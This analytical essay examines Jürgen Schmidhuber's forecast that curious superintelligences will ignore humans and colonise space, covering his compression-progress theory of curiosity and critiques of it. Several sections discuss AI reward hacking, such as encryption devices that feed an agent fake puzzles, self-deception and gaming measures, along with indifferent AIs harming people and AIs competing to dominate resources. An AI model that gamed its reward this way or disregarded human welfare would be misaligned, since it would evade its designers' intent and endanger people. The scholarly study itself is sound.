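# The claim that curious superintelligences will mostly ignore humans and expand into space

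## What Schmidhuber claims and how he has argued it

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, has directed the AI laboratory IDSIA in Lugano, Switzerland, since 1995 and later also took charge of the AI Initiative at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia (Kreye, *Human Beings Will Become Less Important*). He is best known for long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network that he and his students developed in the 1990s. Google, Apple and Amazon later built it into speech recognition, translation and voice assistants.

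Schmidhuber also predicts that, in the long run, AIs far smarter than people will set their own goals, and that most of them will find other AIs and the opportunities of space more interesting than human beings. He expects them to spread through the solar system and then the galaxy, because that is where nearly all the matter and energy is, and to have little to do with people. After describing this expansion to Deutsche Telekom in April 2017, he said it was why he was "not worried at all," and that nobody else had reason to worry either.

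### The ideas he relies on

Much of the argument starts from reinforcement learning, a way of training an agent (any system that perceives and acts) by reward. The agent tries things, receives numbers that score the results, and changes itself to get a higher total. Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, explains this with a battery-powered robot. The robot receives negative numbers when its battery is low or it bumps into an obstacle, and positive ones at the charging station. Nobody shows it a route. One of its neural networks, the world model, learns to predict what will happen after each movement. Another, the controller, uses those predictions to test plans before acting. If a plan would end in a collision, the controller tries another.

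An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. For the robot, a high total reward is the final goal. Reaching the charger and steering around a chair on the way are instrumental goals, and the robot would give up both if it could get the reward another way.

The battery robot works for external reward, attached to goals that its designer chose. Since 1990 Schmidhuber has also worked on agents that generate intrinsic reward for their own learning, which he calls artificial curiosity. At the AI for Good summit in Geneva on June 7, 2017, he described one such agent, a small robot that learns like a baby. His example, according to session captions from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, was letting apples fall to see how they accelerate. When the robot works out something it did not know, the module that chooses its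 experiments receives an internal reward, so that module comes to favor experiments that teach the robot something. His technical papers measure this learning as compression progress, which is the number of bits a learner saves when it encodes its past observations with an improved model.

Schmidhuber uses the phrase "set their own goals" throughout his talks, but not always in the same sense. A curious robot chooses its own experiments, but only as a means to earn reward for learning, under a rule that a designer wrote. Sometimes he means that AIs will have more freedom than this. In *Falling Walls*, his 2017 essay for Scientific American, he expects future AIs to have a great variety of utility functions (numerical statements of what an agent is trying to maximize), many of which will arise automatically. He notes that his lab had already evolved some before the turn of the millennium.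 Such an AI might end up with final goals that no person wrote, and these need not include curiosity.

A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Schmidhuber expects it to come from recursive self-improvement. In most machine learning, a person designs the rule that adjusts the strength of a network's connections, and learning doesn't change that rule. Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis dealt with programs that also inspect and rewrite their own learning rule, then use the improved rule to look for an even better one, limited only by computability and physics.

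The forecast also depends on cheaper hardware. He assumes that the price of computation falls tenfold every five years. The largest LSTMs of 2017 had about a billion connections, while the human cortex has more than 100,000 billion, or about 100,000 times as many. Closing that gap would take five tenfold steps, or 25 years. In an interview with the consultancy BCG, *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he gave the date as 2041. The number of connections does not measure ability, so the forecast needs a further assumption, which he stated in Geneva, that self-improving software will not lag far behind the hardware.

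### His statements from 2012 to 2026

Parts of this picture predate Schmidhuber's version. In the early 1980s the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any technologically capable species would explore the galaxy with self-replicating probes, and that their absence from our solar system means no such species exists. *Self replicating probes in SETI* recounts the dispute that followed. The writer Charles Platt, in a passage that Elon University reproduces, thought that robots in search of cheap energy and raw materials would move some of their operations to the asteroid belt, because it has plenty of minerals and no regulators.

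In 2012, Schmidhuber replied to the philosopher David Chalmers's analysis of the idea that machine intelligence might grow far beyond human intelligence. He wrote that the goals of curious AIs may sometimes conflict with human goals, a more guarded statement than most of what he has told journalists since.

By the WIRED2016 conference he was giving dates for this expansion. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* quotes him as expecting trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt in 2050 and the colonization of the galaxy "a few million years later." The headline gives the earlier date for the later event. He said humans would not play a big role in space, "but that's ok."

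He repeated the claim throughout 2017. In an April 18 interview with the Guardian, quoted by Axios, he said that AIs "will see little point in getting stuck to our bit of the biosphere" and would move out to where the resources are. In a speech in Geneva that June, he gave the physical reason: Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light and the rest escapes, which he said would not last. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) quotes the main parts of the speech, including his view that the expansion will begin this century and that AIs will travel by radio at the speed of light.

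Neither statement explains much about why the AIs would lose interest in people. Schmidhuber gave a reason when BCG asked him whether superintelligence might be dangerous. He answered that most beings are mostly interested in others similar to themselves, because they share goals with them and can therefore collaborate or compete. He said that politicians pay attention to other politicians, and reporters to other reporters. Superintelligent AIs, in his view, will likewise pay attention to other superintelligent AIs, and "not so much" to humans, frogs or ants.

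The *Falling Walls* essay, which he wrote ahead of a conference in Berlin that November, is his fullest statement of the claim. He writes that space is hostile to humans but friendly to suitably designed robots, and that it offers far more resources than the biosphere. He predicts that some AIs will stay fascinated with life, at least as long as they do not fully understand it, but that most will be more interested in the new opportunities for robots and software life in space. Self-copying robot factories will transform the solar system, then the galaxy, and within billions of years the rest of the reachable universe.

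Schmidhuber expects ecologies of many AIs to carry out this expansion, competing intensely and pursuing goals that partly conflict and change quickly. He thinks science fiction is wrong to put a single AI in charge. Some people may hope to join in by uploading, or copying their minds into computers. He considers this physically plausible, but thinks an uploaded mind would have to change "beyond recognition" to keep up with its competitors.

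In *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (The Hindu, December 2017), Schmidhuber said that AIs will be "super interested in us" and in their own origins as long as they do not understand life and civilization. In the long run, he said, they will care much more about other AIs and will emigrate.

In later statements, Schmidhuber still predicts that AIs will expand into space, but his other points vary. According to show notes on VoiceRank for a June 2023 interview, he thinks people often exaggerate the existential risk from AI compared with threats that already exist, and that there are intrinsic limits to how far anyone can guarantee human values in advanced systems. In the 2024 talk, at an event of the Spanish bank BBVA, he distinguished AIs that are tools of humans from AIs that drive themselves. He said that the near future will center on humans and only the long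 run on self-driven AIs. He added that AIs without the freedom to set their own goals will not become as smart as those with it.

Metacast's interview *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), released in January but filmed earlier, has a warmer tone. According to the host's description, superintelligent AI scientists will feel moved to protect life but will care more about one another and about cosmic expansion than about earthly matters.

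On May 9, 2026, Schmidhuber gave a lecture in Rovinj, Croatia, on "Modern AI and the Future of the Universe." Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he discussed self-replicating machines and the long-term evolution of the cosmos, but it mentions no prediction that AIs will ignore people. According to the same account, he said that AI already dominates the digital world but has not yet conquered the physical one. This matters for his forecast because building self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt is physical work. In the 2024 talk, he had said that no AI-driven robot could do what a twelve-year-old boy can do with a football.

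Schmidhuber's timetable has also changed. In 2016 and April 2017 he said expansion through the galaxy would take a few million years, or a couple of million; from June 2017 he said a few hundred thousand. The far edge of the Milky Way is roughly 75,000 light years from Earth. Machines would have to average about 4 percent of the speed of light to reach it in two million years, and about 25 percent to reach it in 300,000. Travelling by radio does not remove this constraint, because something slower than the signal must first carry a receiver there. Schmidhuber acknowledges in the essay that setting up the stations will take considerable time. His argument about humans depends little on which figure is right.

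### The argument as five premises

Put in order, the case runs like this:

1. Superintelligences will set their own goals, out of curiosity.
2. Once they understand life, they will care more about other AIs and about new opportunities than about humans.
3. Most resources are in space.
4. So they will go there.
5. So they will leave humans largely alone.

Schmidhuber asserts each of these somewhere, though seldom in this order. He often leaves out the steps between them, and those steps are most of what this reconstruction adds.

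He states the first premise outright, but only about "many" curious AIs. He has never denied that people will go on building AIs as tools, or that armies will use them. When an audience member asked in 2024 how to prevent malicious uses, he answered that nobody can, and that hydrogen bombs worried him more. His forecast therefore covers only part of what AI might do to people.

The third premise is a plain physical claim and appears in nearly everything he has said on the subject. The fourth follows from it only if the AIs want resources, and curiosity does not obviously make them want any, since a machine could be curious about something that takes few resources to study, such as beetles. Futurism reports that curiosity itself will carry AIs across the galaxy, but in the 2024 talk Schmidhuber gave a different motive: they will go where the matter and energy are in order "to build more and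 even bigger AIs." On that account resources are an instrumental goal, useful for whatever else the AIs want. The competition he describes in the essay also gives them a reason to seek resources, since an AI that has to survive among rivals has a use for energy whether or not it is curious.

On the fifth premise, Schmidhuber told The Hindu that the AIs will be far away and will have "very little, if anything, to do with humans." This combines two separate reasons, that the AIs will be elsewhere and that they will not care about humans. Neither is enough to show that humans would be safe. In the essay, only *most* AIs turn toward space, and if the factories number in the trillions, the minority that stays near Earth could still be very large. A strictly indifferent AI would not want to hurt humans, but it would give no weight to what happens to them and so would have no reason to avoid hurting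 them by accident. Schmidhuber partly concedes this in the same interview, where he grants that humans have accidentally wiped out many species, including some they never knew existed.

### Two accounts of what AIs will find interesting

His statements differ most on the second premise, and the differences are too large to be explained by an interviewer's editing. He told BCG that AIs will attend to humans about as much as people attend to ants. A few months later he told The Hindu that they will be "super interested in us." In the 2024 talk he seems to expect this interest to last after the takeover, saying that when almost all intelligence is outside human brains, AI scientists will still be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilization.

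Schmidhuber appears to use two different accounts of interest. In the first, interest depends on similarity. If beings attend to those who share their goals, a superintelligence has little reason to look at humans even at first, because they are already too unlike it. In the second, interest depends on learning. If an AI earns reward by learning, humans and their history deserve a lot of attention at first and less as the AI comes to understand them. His remarks about AIs that do not yet "fully understand" life fit this second account, as does all his technical work on curiosity. But in these interviews he does not derive the loss of interest from compression progress. That derivation is a reconstruction from his papers, and in public he mostly argues from similarity.

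The two accounts differ about the early period, when humans and superintelligences would live closest together. On the similarity account, superintelligences have little interest in people from the start. On the learning account, people are for a time among the most interesting objects available, which could be good or bad for them. Neither account explains the protective motive in the 2025 interview. An AI that wants to protect life is not indifferent to it, and a reward for learning does not produce that wish without some further argument.

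Schmidhuber acknowledges that similarity can also lead to conflict. He told The Hindu that the time to be afraid of someone is when you share goals and have to fight over them. He concludes that AIs will fight with other AIs rather than with people. But humans and AIs would share at least some instrumental goals, most obviously getting energy, and his own 2012 remark allows for conflict. By his definition of interest, a human population that stood in the way of something an AI wanted would count as a competitor, and so would become interesting to it.

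Schmidhuber has not always sounded equally sure. In April 2017, his message was "Nobody else has reason to worry." When a questioner in 2024 asked for reassuring words about losing control of AI, he replied that he did not exactly have a reassuring message, though he did not see much reason to worry.

### What he predicts and what he approves of

When Schmidhuber makes this forecast, he tends to add that it is no cause for regret. "We are not going to stay the crown of creation, that's clear," he told the Geneva audience, adding that people can still feel beauty in being part of a grander process. In the essay he describes human civilization as an important step, though not the last, on the universe's path toward higher complexity. He compares the next step to the origin of life more than 3.5 billion years ago, and calls it a privilege to witness its beginnings.

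This is an evaluation, and it could be wrong even if the prediction is right. Someone could agree that AIs will fill the galaxy and think it a great loss that humans will not be the ones to do it. The evaluation also does not support the prediction, although his phrasing can make it seem to. In Geneva he said that the universe "wants to become intelligent." Read literally, this is a claim about cosmic purpose, for which he offers no argument. It could also be a loose description of a past trend toward complexity, but that trend does not determine what a particular AI will do with a particular planet.

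In the "crown of creation" line, Schmidhuber says it is acceptable that humans will play no significant role in spreading intelligence across the cosmos. He does not write that their extinction would be acceptable, and when The Hindu asked whether humans might go the way of the Neanderthals, he said no. But his standard does not by itself distinguish between the two outcomes, since a galaxy full of competing AIs would count as a step toward higher complexity whether or not there were still people on Earth.

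## How compression progress decides what a curious AI finds interesting

According to the learning account of interest, an AI pays attention to people while it is still learning from them, then turns to something else. Schmidhuber's technical papers define this idea exactly, which makes it possible to work out when a curious agent would lose interest in something and where it might look next.

### A compressor and a controller

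In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) gives a curious agent the same two parts as the battery robot, a world model and a controller. The model compresses everything the agent has observed and done, and the controller receives intrinsic reward each time a learning algorithm improves the model.

Good predictions let an agent compress its records. If a model predicts most of a record correctly, the agent can store the model and a list of the model's mistakes, then rebuild the whole record from them. Schmidhuber's standard example, in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), is Newton's law of gravity. The law fits into a short piece of code but shortens the description of many observations of falling apples. General relativity allows further compression because it explains deviations from Newton's predictions. The theory defines a discovery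 as an unusually large improvement in compression.

The agent also keeps its raw data permanently. Schmidhuber calls this data "holy" because it is the agent's only basis for knowing anything about the world.

### The reward formula

In its simplest form, the intrinsic reward is:

r = C(p, h) − C(p′, h)

Here h is the agent's full history of observations, actions and rewards up to the moment of the test. The old model is p, and p′ is the new model that the learning algorithm has just produced. C(p, h) is the number of bits the agent needs to encode h using p, counting both the description of the model and the corrections for its errors. The reward r is therefore the agent's compression progress in bits.

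Both models have to be tested on the same history. Otherwise an agent could appear to learn simply by moving somewhere more predictable. The model's size has to count too, because a model that had memorized the history would make no mistakes but would be as long as the history itself. The value of r is negative if the new model is worse than the old one.

Schmidhuber also gives a version of C that accounts for running time, where making a model twice as fast counts as much as making it one bit shorter.

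Schmidhuber distinguishes beauty from interest. Data is beautiful to an observer who can encode it in few bits, and interesting while the observer is learning to encode it in fewer. An agent could therefore find something very beautiful but have no reason to look at it again, because it can't compress it any further.

### Three sources of a million bits

Suppose an agent records a million bits from each of three sources. The first emits pure noise, like coin tosses. The second repeats a pattern that the agent's model already contains, so the agent needs only about 1,000 bits to record which pattern it was and how long it ran. The third looks like noise at first, but it has a structure that the agent can learn in two stages. After both stages, the agent can compress the million bits to 100,000, including the description of the structure.

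| Source | Bits needed on arrival | After first stage of study | After second stage | After further study | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Known pattern | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Learnable pattern | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 |

The third source yields a reward of 600,000, then 300,000, then nothing. The remaining 100,000 bits are detail that no model can shorten. The agent still needs them to reproduce the record, and they might matter a great deal to somebody else. But studying them earns no reward, so the agent now finds the third source as boring as the other two.

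More data of the same kind does not renew the agent's interest. If the source emits another million bits with the same structure, the agent's current model can already encode them in 100,000 bits or fewer. No better model exists, so there is no compression progress to reward. The source would become interesting again only if its data contained a new regularity.

An agent's total reward over its life is the number of bits needed to encode all its observations as they arrived, minus the number needed to encode the complete record at the end (leaving aside the model the agent started with). In the example, the three sources took 2,001,000 bits to encode on arrival and 1,101,000 at the end, so the total reward is 900,000 bits. An agent with this drive therefore gets the most reward from data that takes many bits to encode when it arrives and few soon afterward.

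### When the agent moves on

An agent may leave a source well before it has learned everything there. According to *Driven by Compression Progress*, it also gets bored where learning takes more effort than it would elsewhere. Suppose the first stage of the learnable pattern takes one hour and the second takes three. The agent learns at 600,000 bits an hour in the first stage but only 100,000 in the second. If another source offers 150,000 bits an hour, the agent will switch after the first stage, leaving the second stage's 300,000 bits unlearned.

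Getting to the other source also takes time. Suppose that source would yield 1.5 million bits over ten hours. If the agent needs four hours to reach it, the average over all 14 hours is about 107,000 bits an hour, still better than staying. If it needs six hours, the average falls to about 94,000, and the agent should finish the first source before leaving. These comparisons matter only because time and computing power are limited. Schmidhuber's agent does not discount future rewards, so with enough time it would eventually return for the 300,000 bits it had left behind.

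All this assumes that the agent can predict how much it will learn, which it sometimes can. In an example from the 2010 paper, each red box in an environment holds a new, easily learned geometric pattern, and each blue box holds a noise generator. The controller only has to learn to open the next unopened red box, and that rule works in places the agent has never visited. A controller could presumably also learn when a whole class of objects has no more learnable patterns.

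*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) examines the harder case, in which the agent has only its own past progress to go on. It redefines interest as the progress an agent can expect from further effort, and examines how well earlier breakthroughs predict later ones. Suppose an agent has tried models of increasing complexity, and let s be the difference in complexity, in bits, between the model that gave the last breakthrough and the most complex model tried so far. Under two standard assumptions about what kinds of data the world contains, the chance of another breakthrough is roughly 2⁻ˢ, so each further bit without success halves it, and ten bits cut it to about a thousandth.

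The number and size of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter compared with how recent the last one was, so the agent ranks an object it learned a little from just now above one it learned an enormous amount from long ago. This ranking is a prediction about typical objects and can be wrong about a particular one, because some data has a deep regularity that the agent would find only after a long stretch of failure. The proofs also use a scale of effort that mostly corresponds to physically impossible running times, though the same trends appeared in experiments with three kinds of simple universal computer.

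The 2026 paper also makes clear that interest depends on what the agent has already stored. A new object may be random, contain a pattern of its own, or shorten the description of older data. An inscription in two languages can do the last of these, because a few lines of it can make a whole library of undeciphered texts readable.

### What the reward leaves out

The formula includes only the agent's own record and models, not the condition of whatever the agent is studying. Suppose two experiments on an animal would save the same number of bits in the same time, but one would kill it. Both would earn the same immediate reward. The agent has a reason to prefer the harmless experiment only if it expects to learn more from the animal later, and that reason weakens as it learns.

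The agent may not even need the animal to learn what remains. Schmidhuber lists two ways to earn the reward: gathering new data and finding better ways to compress stored data. An agent with a thorough enough recording could continue with the second after the animal was gone.

A reward of zero gives the controller no reason to approach a boring object, but also no reason to avoid disturbing it. If the agent needs a site for a telescope, a meadow that it fully understands is no better protected than bare rock. Boredom therefore redirects the agent's attention without supplying the concern or restraint that Schmidhuber's forecast requires.

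In his general theory, the agent's total reward can combine intrinsic reward with external reward, so a designer could restrain the agent by using the external part to penalize harm to living things. But any protection would then come from the penalty, whether or not the agent was curious.

### The noisy-TV problem

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, received reward in proportion to their prediction errors. He assumed that errors would lead an agent to places where its model could improve. But an agent can watch random static on a television forever, making errors and learning nothing, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. In 1991 Schmidhuber changed the reward from the error to the reduction in error. Under the new rule, an agent gets no reward in the long run for watching static or for sitting in a dark room, where every prediction is right.

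Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, tested compression progress as a reward for a learner that divided its training among 24 families of learnable grid puzzles and 8 families of random ones. An even division would have put 25 percent of the training into the random puzzles. The learner put 50 percent there when rewarded for prediction error and 22 percent when rewarded for compression progress.

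The gain in learning was smaller. The compression-progress learner reached an accuracy of 38.7 percent, against 33.8 percent with prediction error and 37.6 percent with an even division among sources. A learner that knew from the start which families were random reached 39.1 percent. In this experiment, compression progress avoided the lower accuracy that came with prediction error, but it beat an even division by only about one percentage point.

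A limited learner also has no sure way to recognize noise. The digits of π look random to a simple statistical model, although a short program generates all of them. An agent that cannot find the program will treat the digits as noise and lose interest in them.

### Puzzles an agent could make for itself

The formula doesn't require an agent to study the external world. In the 2010 paper, Schmidhuber expects curious agents to also create purely "mental" patterns, such as number sequences that obey mathematical laws the agents had not known. He compares them to theoreticians who sometimes care little about the external world. Herrmann and Schmidhuber want systems that alternate between learning and generating new problems, without a human choosing them. Such an AI could satisfy its curiosity for a long time without leaving its data center.

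Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the drive would lead a superintelligence to something much less worthwhile than mathematics. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Schmidhuber proposed gains in compression as the goal to give an AI, because science and art both produce them. Yudkowsky objected from the audience, and later described the exchange in a talk at Stanford, *The AI Alignment Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016). In the transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he agrees that science helps an agent compress its observations, but says the best way to achieve this goal is to build a device that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

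The three-source example shows how much reward this would produce. Suppose the device encrypts a million ones with a secret 128-bit key and displays the result. The result looks like noise, so the agent needs a million bits to store it. Then the device reveals the key. The agent can now replace the whole string with a short program that encrypts a million ones with that key, which might take a few thousand bits. It earns a reward of nearly a million, more than it got from the learnable pattern in total, and the device can repeat the process with a new key.

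Unlike the learnable pattern, which became boring once the agent knew it, the encryption trick keeps earning reward after it is familiar, at least under Schmidhuber's way of counting bits. In his papers, a model can always handle newly arrived data by storing it raw. The old model therefore has to store the full scrambled string plus 128 bits for the key, while the new model needs only the short program. Each new key brings the same saving. Under a different rule, the old model could already include the instruction "when a key turns up, use it on earlier data," and it would shrink the string as soon as the key arrived. The agent would then earn a large reward only once, when it first learned the instruction.

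*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) analyzes a related objection that Steve Rayhawk raised in 2009. A pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long string that looks random. In Rayhawk's version, a seed of n bits produces a string of 2ⁿ bits, so a 20-bit seed produces just over a million bits. An agent that sees the string first and the seed afterward makes enormous compression progress on something most people would find very dull.

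Looks shows that the problem depends on how the agent counts computing time. If running time doesn't count, learning the seed saves nothing, because a short program that tries every seed until one matches the beginning of the string is already a compact description of the string. If each doubling of the running time counts as one extra bit, learning the seed saves only about log n bits, or roughly four in the 20-bit case. But Schmidhuber intends the reward for agents with limited computing power. They cannot try every 128-bit key, so the objection still applies to them.

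As a remedy, Looks suggests weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, with zero weight for pseudorandom strings and a positive weight for books or human faces. He admits that this is less elegant. It also changes what Schmidhuber could predict from the theory, because the AI's interests would then depend partly on whoever set the weights.

An agent with control over its own sensors would not need to build a device. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau examined self-deception by artificial agents in a 2011 paper, "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents." Schmidhuber's formula offers some protection against the simplest kind. An agent that only wanted a high external reward might feed itself a signal fixed at the maximum. A compression-seeking agent would get no reward from a constant signal after the first few moments, as in the dark room, but it would get much more from a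 steady supply of fake puzzles.

If Yudkowsky is right, a superintelligence that cared only about compression progress might have no scientific interest in the galaxy. It could still want the galaxy's matter for storage, since it keeps creating records of new puzzles and never deletes them. It would probably also lose interest in people much sooner than Schmidhuber expects, because studying them is a slow way to compress its data by a million bits.

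### Scoring progress on data the agent did not choose

Mittal and Gupta identify conditions under which this kind of cheating cannot benefit the agent. They study Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its intended target once somebody optimizes for it. In their scheme, the agent can train on any data, but its reward depends on a sealed audit, a fixed set of test data that it cannot choose or alter. The reward at each step is the model's previous error on the audit minus its current error.

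With that change, the intermediate errors cancel when the rewards are added together, because each is added once and subtracted once. The total reward is the error at the start minus the error at the end, so an agent cannot earn more than its actual improvement on the audit, however it chooses its training. The total is also finite, because the error cannot fall below the randomness in the test data. Mittal and Gupta checked the core of the argument with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

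The experiments also show what happens when a condition fails. If the agent is scored on data it selects itself, its apparent progress can be about 40 times its progress on the sealed audit. If the reward ignores negative steps, an agent can repeatedly forget and relearn the same thing and collect a reward each time. Schmidhuber's 1991 system had a related flaw. It took the absolute value of the expected change, so it counted getting worse as progress.

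A finite audit can fail if a powerful model can train on the test items, because the model can memorize them. In one experiment, this produced an apparent gain of 2.39 on the error scale, but the model had got worse by 1.50 on fresh data.

Schmidhuber's full formula tests both the old and the new model on the agent's entire history, so forgetting old material lowers the agent's reward. But the agent's actions determine what goes into that history, so the agent can fill it with encrypted strings. A sealed audit would prevent this, but it would also end open-ended curiosity, because once the agent had learned everything the audit could measure, no further discovery would increase its reward.

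### Proofs about agents that seek knowledge

Other researchers have studied curiosity in idealized agents with unlimited computing power. Such an agent assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible and updates these probabilities as it observes. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describe two versions proposed by Orseau and colleagues. An entropy-seeking agent prefers observations it considers improbable, while an information-seeking agent prefers observations it expects to change its beliefs about which environment it is in.

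If the environment is deterministic and some computer program could generate it, the entropy-seeking agent and the information-seeking agent each come to act, given enough time, as successfully by their own standard as an agent that knew the environment. When there is randomness, the entropy-seeking agent runs into the noisy-TV problem again, because noise is always improbable. The information-seeking agent ignores noise once it recognizes it as noise, because watching it would not change the agent's beliefs.

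The agent would also get much less out of an encryption device. Learning a 128-bit key can remove at most 128 bits of uncertainty about the world, however long the encrypted string is. If the agent's initial uncertainty is finite, so is the total information it can ever gain, and it eventually runs out of things to be curious about.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more pessimistic result about agents that explore to find external reward. It considers asymptotically optimal agents, whose expected reward in any computable environment eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best they can still achieve from their present position. The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to almost perfect reward forever (the No Heaven Assumption).

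Under these conditions, an agent that must do well in every computable environment has to try everything. Suppose it stopped testing some strange course of action after a hundred attempts. In some computable environment consistent with everything it had seen, the next attempt would have opened the way to perfect reward forever. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts.

Some of those attempts are dangerous. If each has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, the agent has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand of them, and that chance approaches zero as the number of attempts grows. The agent can escape this only by losing the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an agent that could not destroy itself in the real world would be unable to do very much.

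The theorem applies to any event that can be defined by the agent's record of actions and observations, not just the agent's own death. Either the event happens or the agent becomes unable to cause it. In principle, the event could be the destruction of something the agent was studying.

These assumptions are too strong for the theorem to be a forecast about superintelligences. A highly intelligent agent need not be asymptotically optimal. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes its expected reward given its beliefs, is not asymptotically optimal and may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues also design an agent, Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. It can do this without exploring recklessly if the mentor is trustworthy.

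In the 2010 paper, Schmidhuber acknowledges that curiosity can "kill the cat" and says that he assumes an environment benign enough for exploration to be worthwhile. This assumption concerns the danger to the agent, and he makes no corresponding assumption about what the agent might do to the world.

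## Whether superintelligences would be driven by curiosity

A compression-seeking agent is curious because a designer made it so. Schmidhuber's first premise is the stronger claim that many AIs far smarter than people will have a drive of this kind, because those without one will fall behind.

### Why Schmidhuber expects curious AIs to be smarter

In the 2024 talk, Schmidhuber contrasted AIs that "slavishly imitate" what people have taught them with AIs that learn as babies do. He said that babies don't download all the data from Facebook, but invent experiments and learn from the results how the world works and how to solve problems in it. This is why he claims that AIs need the freedom to set their own goals.

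A curious system, which looks for problems just beyond its ability as well as practicing the tasks people set for it, picks up skills that nobody thought to ask for. Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They trained agents in 54 environments, most of them video games, with no reward except for their own prediction errors. The agents still scored well in many of the games. But game designers usually put new scenery behind success, so an agent that looks for the unfamiliar also gets further in the game. Curiosity may not help as much with problems where progress doesn't lead to something new.

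Schmidhuber's own theory of self-improvement doesn't require an AI to choose its goals. His Gödel machine, a design from 2003, can rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the change is useful according to its utility function. In the email interview *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he calls the machine "theoretically optimal in a certain sense" for arbitrary user-defined tasks. In theory, then, an AI could be highly intelligent while pursuing a goal set by somebody else. His claim about freedom must concern AIs with limited time and computing power, which cannot prove in advance what will be worth knowing.

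The practical systems described in Schmidhuber's *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026) also need a standard for judging the changes they make to themselves. One method from the 1990s makes a program continually find self-modifications that raise its reward per unit of time. Schmidhuber has also combined self-improvement with artificial curiosity, but this is only one of several lines of work.

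On September 24, 2026, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in *The Next Frontier* that Schmidhuber would become its Chief Scientific Advisor while keeping his existing posts, and would take part in its Recursive Self-Improvement Lab. The lab aims to start a compounding cycle of discoveries that improve machine intelligence. People chose that goal, and an AI could work toward it without being curious about anything else.

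### The selection argument

Schmidhuber has a second argument about which goals AIs will end up with, and it doesn't mention curiosity. The same passage appears in his 2012 reply to Chalmers and in the email interview. If somebody publishes the code of a practical self-improving AI that accepts any utility function, many users will give their copies different goals, often partly in conflict with human goals. The laws of physics and the availability of resources will then determine which goals help AIs to multiply and dominate. As for which values are good, he writes that "the survivors will define this in hindsight," since only survivors promote their values.

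The two arguments agree only if curiosity is one of the goals that selection favors. It might be, since an AI that learns more may find better ways to mine an asteroid or collect sunlight. But selection favors goals that lead an AI to gain resources and copy itself, and studying things for their own sake takes resources and copies away from that work.

Even slightly slower growth matters over a long time. Suppose curious AIs hold 99 percent of all resources and grow by 9 percent a year, because they use a small share of their resources on studies that never help them grow. The other 1 percent belongs to AIs that study only what helps them grow, and these grow by 10 percent a year. The second group catches up after about 500 years, far less than the few hundred thousand years Schmidhuber allows for settling the galaxy.

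This calculation assumes that curious AIs can't postpone studying the universe. Schmidhuber's formal agent doesn't discount future rewards, so a clever one might spend its first million years only growing, and study the universe afterward. During that time it would copy itself as fast as its rivals. Selection acts on what AIs do, and AIs with very different final goals may do the same things for a long time. So the selection argument doesn't rule curiosity out, but it gives no particular reason to expect it.

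Schmidhuber expects many AIs with conflicting goals, and a forecast that most will be curious leaves open what the others will do. If selection favors the others, they might not remain a minority. He also doesn't explain why most users would choose curiosity when they can give an AI any goal they like.

At present, customers do much of the selecting among AI systems. In the 2024 talk, Schmidhuber said that AI companies compete to make products people want to buy, which he called "a tremendous bias in humankind towards good AI." This competition favors curiosity only where it makes a better product. An assistant that neglected its work to pursue its own questions would probably not sell.

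### The orthogonality thesis

Asking which goals will win assumes that a highly intelligent AI could have any of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended this assumption in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, where he argued that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis). By intelligence he means roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. An AI could use that skill to understand the cosmos or to make as many paperclips as possible, and getting better at planning would not by itself give it a reason to stop making paperclips.

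The thesis has exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, for instance, and an AI that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible. Most superintelligences could still be curious, but a prediction that they will be needs a reason other than their intelligence.

The main objection comes from moral philosophers who think that certain things really are worth wanting, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would recognize this and be moved by it. If they are right, a superintelligence might come to value understanding, whatever its original goal was. Bostrom replies that skill at prediction and planning need not bring this kind of insight. Even if a perfectly rational being would be moved by moral truths, a machine could be extremely good at getting what it wants without being rational in that fuller sense.

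The objection would be awkward for Schmidhuber to use. If intelligence led AIs to value whatever is truly valuable, they would presumably value human lives too, which would contradict his forecast that they will be indifferent to people.

He can make a better case from how minds develop. A paperclip maximizer may be possible, but no learner becomes superintelligent without exploring a great deal, and that much exploration requires curiosity. Even if this is true, the AI may or may not want knowledge for its own sake.

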